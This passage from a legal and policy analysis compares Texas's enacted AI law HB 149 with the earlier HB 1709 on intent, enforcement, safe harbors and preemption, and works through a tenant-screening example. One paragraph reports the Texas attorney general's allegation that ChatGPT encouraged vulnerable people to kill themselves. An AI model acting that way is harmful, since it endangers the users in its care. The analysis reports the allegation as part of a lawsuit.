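| Definitions are too broad | No high-risk category, but a wider definition of AI (§ 551.001) | Partly met |
| Only intentional wrongdoers should be liable | Bans on private companies require intent (§§ 552.052, 552.055–552.057) | Met, except for biometric data |
| Companies should not answer for users' misuse | No liability if another person uses the system in a banned way (§ 552.105(e)(1)) | Met |
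| Individuals should not be able to sue | No private right of action (§ 552.101(b)) | Met |
| Existing law already covers discrimination | Bans only discrimination that is already illegal, but adds new fines (§§ 552.056, 552.105) | Partly met |
| Compliance costs too much | No required risk policies, reports or impact assessments | Met |
| State rules should align with federal frameworks | A limited defense tied to federal guidance (§ 552.105(e)(2)) | Partly met |
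| State laws conflict with one another | Preempts local rules only (§ 552.003) | Not met |
| Companies need a chance to fix honest mistakes | 60-day cure period (§ 552.104) | Met |

### The high-risk category and its paperwork

Companies gained most from the HB 1709 provisions that Capriglione left out. HB 149 has no high-risk category, so it requires none of the earlier bill's reports, impact assessments or risk management policies. It also drops the duty to keep records of generative AI training data. It covers distributors only in its bans on sexual material, so an app store that carries a biased hiring tool has no duty under HB 149 to withdraw it.

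HB 149 defines AI more broadly than Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* did. The earlier bill covered only machine learning and related technologies, while the wording that the Senate committee put into HB 149 might also include some older software that was not trained on data. Mann complained in the Florida letter about definitions that covered customer service chats and productivity software. HB 149's definition covers them too, but this has little effect on their makers because merely building or using an AI system creates no duties for most private companies. The main exception is health care, where providers must tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment.

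### Intent and misuse

The discrimination ban requires intent, as it did in the filed bill, and disparate impact alone cannot prove it. The other bans on private companies have similar conditions. A company may not build or deploy AI that "intentionally aims" to incite self-harm, violence or crime. HB 1709 would have banned any system capable of producing unlawful sexual images, while HB 149 bans only systems whose developer or distributor has the "sole intent" of producing or distributing them. The sole-intent condition protects the maker of a general-purpose image generator, but it might also protect the maker of a deepfake app who can point to a second, lawful purpose.

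The ban on sexual chatbots that imitate children is less clear. It applies to anyone who "intentionally" develops or distributes such a system. If a user coaxes an ordinary chatbot into this behavior, the developer meant to build the chatbot but did not intend the conversation. A court would probably require the developer to have intended both the chatbot and the behavior.

Biometric data is the exception to the intent standard. The ban on identifying people from biometric data applies only to government, but its last subsection makes any violation of Texas's older biometric privacy law a violation of HB 149 too. The older law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing fingerprints, voiceprints or face geometry for a commercial purpose. A company that breaks it carelessly could apparently be fined under both laws. HB 149 does exempt the use of biometric data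 to train AI models, unless someone uses the system to identify specific individuals.

Texas went further on misuse than CCIA had asked in Connecticut. HB 149 protects a defendant whenever "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way, even if the defendant has not met the law's other requirements.

### Enforcement and the defenses

Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149. State licensing agencies can add their own sanctions, including fines of up to $100,000, but only after a company has been found to have violated the law and the attorney general has recommended sanctions. HB 1709 would have let the agencies act on their own.

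The attorney general must wait out the 60-day cure period before suing, even if he thinks the violation cannot be cured. It is unclear how a company would cure an intent to discriminate, though withdrawing the system would presumably count. Under HB 149, courts decide which violations are curable. The penalty for an uncured violation is $10,000 to $12,000 if the court considers it curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if not. Under HB 1709, the higher range also applied to any banned use that a company failed to cure in time.

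DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) noted that the law has several safe harbors. One applies only if a company both discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework. A company that discovers a violation through testing or outside feedback has a defense without following any framework.

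These defenses fit an intent standard badly because they depend on a company discovering its violation, and a company that intends to discriminate already knows about it. They would be most useful to a company in which one manager built a discriminatory tool on purpose and colleagues found out later. HB 149 does not explicitly require the company to stop using the tool at that point, although a court would probably expect it to.

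The sandbox is not in the table because it meets none of CCIA's objections. In HB 1709, it suspended many of the bill's own duties. Under HB 149, participants must still obey all the bans and disclosure rules, and the sandbox suspends only requirements in other Texas laws, such as licensing. That could help a start-up testing AI in a licensed profession, but it offers little to a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot.

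### The attorney general's demands for information

HB 149 lets the attorney general demand information about any AI system, not only a high-risk one. HB 1709 would have required him to have reasonable cause to believe a company was violating the law, but under HB 149 he needs only a consumer complaint, submitted through his website, that alleges a violation.

Under HB 149, the attorney general can ask for the system's purpose, the types of data used to train it, its inputs and outputs, performance metrics, known limitations, and the safeguards used after launch. Much of this list repeats, almost word for word, what a deployer would have had to include in HB 1709's impact assessment. The main omission is the analysis of discrimination risks, although the attorney general can also request any other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. A cautious company might therefore keep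 much of the same paperwork, but it can decide how much, and it faces no fine just for having none.

### A tenant-screening tool under both bills

Suppose a company that rents out thousands of apartments buys a screening tool from a software vendor. The tool scores applicants on credit history, past evictions and income, and the landlord rejects everyone below a cutoff. The landlord turns away 30 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of white applicants, a disparity neither company intended.

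HB 1709 would have classified the tool as high-risk, because the bill counts housing as a consequential decision and the score outweighs every other factor. It would have required the vendor to tell the landlord about any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the landlord to assess that risk every year and record what it had done about it. That might have exposed the gap, though a landlord that doesn't record applicants' race would have found it harder to measure.

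The gap would have counted as algorithmic discrimination only if it was already illegal, which it may well have been. In a 2015 case from Texas, the US Supreme Court held that the federal Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, although a landlord can defend a policy that serves a valid interest. A landlord that discovered illegal discrimination would have had to notify the state and the affected applicants, and to suspend the tool if it broke the bill's rules. A landlord that skipped the assessment could have been fined $50,000 to $100,000 after the 30-day cure period, whether or not the gap was illegal. But one that did all its paperwork would have been presumed to have used reasonable care and might have paid nothing.

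HB 1709 would not necessarily have required anyone to tell applicants about the tool. Its notice requirement covered systems intended to interact with consumers, and software that scores applications in the background arguably doesn't interact with them.

The landlord has almost certainly not violated HB 149. It did not intend to discriminate, and the gap alone cannot prove that it did. If it then learned of the gap but kept the tool because fewer tenants miss their rent, the attorney general would have a better case, but probably not a winning one, because courts generally distinguish between wanting a discriminatory result and tolerating it. A city could not adopt its own rule on screening software, because HB 149 preempts local rules on the use of any AI system, not only high-risk ones.

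A rejected applicant can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, but HB 149 does little to help her find out about the tool. She can complain to the attorney general, who may then demand the tool's performance metrics, but HB 149 doesn't require him to investigate or to show her what he finds.

In defending HB 1709, the Transparency Coalition objected to laws that focus on intentional discrimination. That objection is much stronger against HB 149, which leaves unintended harm entirely to other laws. Capriglione argued that the law had to be modest. After the signing, he told IAPP that "we didn't want to be overburdensome", that the aim was to protect people from "some of the biggest harms", and that lawmakers had listened to industry. These reasons explain why he chose a narrow law, but they don't answer the objection, since wrongly losing a home is a serious harm even when it is unintended.

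The example also brings two of CCIA's principles into conflict. In its 2025 overview, CCIA argued that liability should fall on "the party best positioned to prevent harm". Here that is either the vendor, which designed the score, or the landlord, which chose the cutoff. HB 149 holds neither responsible. That result follows from CCIA's other principle, that only intentional wrongdoers should be liable, and CCIA has not explained how the two fit together.

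### What CCIA said after the signing

CCIA does not appear to have published any judgment of HB 149. The 2025 overview came out in November 2025, five months after Abbott signed the law, but the only Texas bill it names is HB 3808, as an example of bills creating study groups or task forces. CCIA considers such groups beneficial. In its outlook for 2026, CCIA named New York, California, Connecticut and Florida as states to watch, but not Texas.

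Mann's Florida letter of January 2026 does not mention Texas either. He wrote that more balanced laws prioritize "regulator-led enforcement" and let companies correct good-faith errors before punitive penalties apply. HB 149 does both and would have been a useful example. But he also criticized the Florida bill's "knowing or reckless" standard as undefined and said it invited litigation over intent. HB 149 does not define intent, so CCIA could make a similar complaint about Texas.

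Three days later, CCIA (2026) publicized the letter in a press release that also doesn't mention HB 149. In April, as Florida's legislature prepared to reconsider the bill in a special session, CCIA (2026) again warned of vague definitions and fragmented regulation. CCIA was willing to challenge Texas laws, having won a preliminary injunction against the state's app store law around the turn of the year, so HB 149 probably worried it much less.

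### Enforcement since January 2026

No lawsuit under HB 149 appears to have become public by early December 2026. This may be partly because the legislature gave the attorney general until 1 September 2026 to set up the complaint page, and he could not use HB 149's power to demand information without it. He could still have sent notices of violation based on other evidence, but if companies fixed the problems within 60 days, those notices would not have led to lawsuits.

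Texas has other laws that are easier to use. On 23 October 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety marketing (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Paxton's office alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The office asked the court to block minors' access and to require outside approval of new models.

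To use HB 149's ban on AI that encourages suicide, Paxton would have had to prove that OpenAI built or deployed ChatGPT with that aim. A case about misleading safety claims does not require such proof. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) described the consumer protection statute as already broad and Paxton's suits against companies such as Roblox and TikTok as expanding its reach. The statute also lets him demand information before suing. HB 149's cure period and defenses apply only to cases under HB 149, so they protect technology companies much less than the table suggests.

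Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator from Dallas, will replace Paxton as attorney general in January 2027. He wants the office to concentrate on consumer protection (Asch, 2026, *Texas' new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection*). Only the attorney general can enforce HB 149, so Johnson's priorities will matter a great deal. The political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus said the attorney general has "enormous discretion" over which cases to pursue (Rahman, 2026, *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda*). Johnson presumably has no deep objection to HB 149, since the Senate passed it unanimously, according to the enacted text. But he would have the same difficulty proving intent, so he too may prefer to use the consumer protection statute.

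### Federal preemption

Abbott signed HB 149 while Congress was considering a budget bill that would ban states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, with the loss of federal funds as a penalty. In the signing message that accompanies the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he wrote that he was signing because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". He added that if federal law prohibited state enforcement, he would instruct executive agencies to protect the state's federal funding. The Senate removed the ban from the bill nine days after he signed.

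The Trump administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disputes that a president or an agency can preempt state law in this way.

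HB 149 is a less obvious target for a lawsuit than Colorado's original law because it does not require companies to prevent unintended discrimination. Colorado dropped that approach in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. A Texas law modeled on HB 1709 might well have drawn a similar lawsuit. Colorado's replacement law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements.

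Congress has not passed a preemption law. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for deployers. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants states to be able to keep stricter rules.

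The FRONTIER Act would probably have little effect on HB 149, which requires no audits, incident reports or published risk information from developers. It would have affected HB 1709 more, since that bill would have required developers to write High-Risk Reports and inform the attorney general of certain risks. Because the act covers requirements like these on developers, it would do little about the patchwork of state laws that CCIA complains of, at least for rules on companies that use AI.

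### The 2027 session

Texas lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on 9 November 2026, the first day they could file for the 2027 session (Ardary, 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*). No proposal to amend HB 149 had attracted notice by early December, though members have until March to file one.

Any amendment would need support from both parties. Cobler (2026), in *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*, reported that Democrats will run the House while Republicans keep the Senate. The new governor and attorney general have both promised more industry regulation and consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. The Democratic House might want to restore some of HB 1709's duties, but the Republican Senate could block them.
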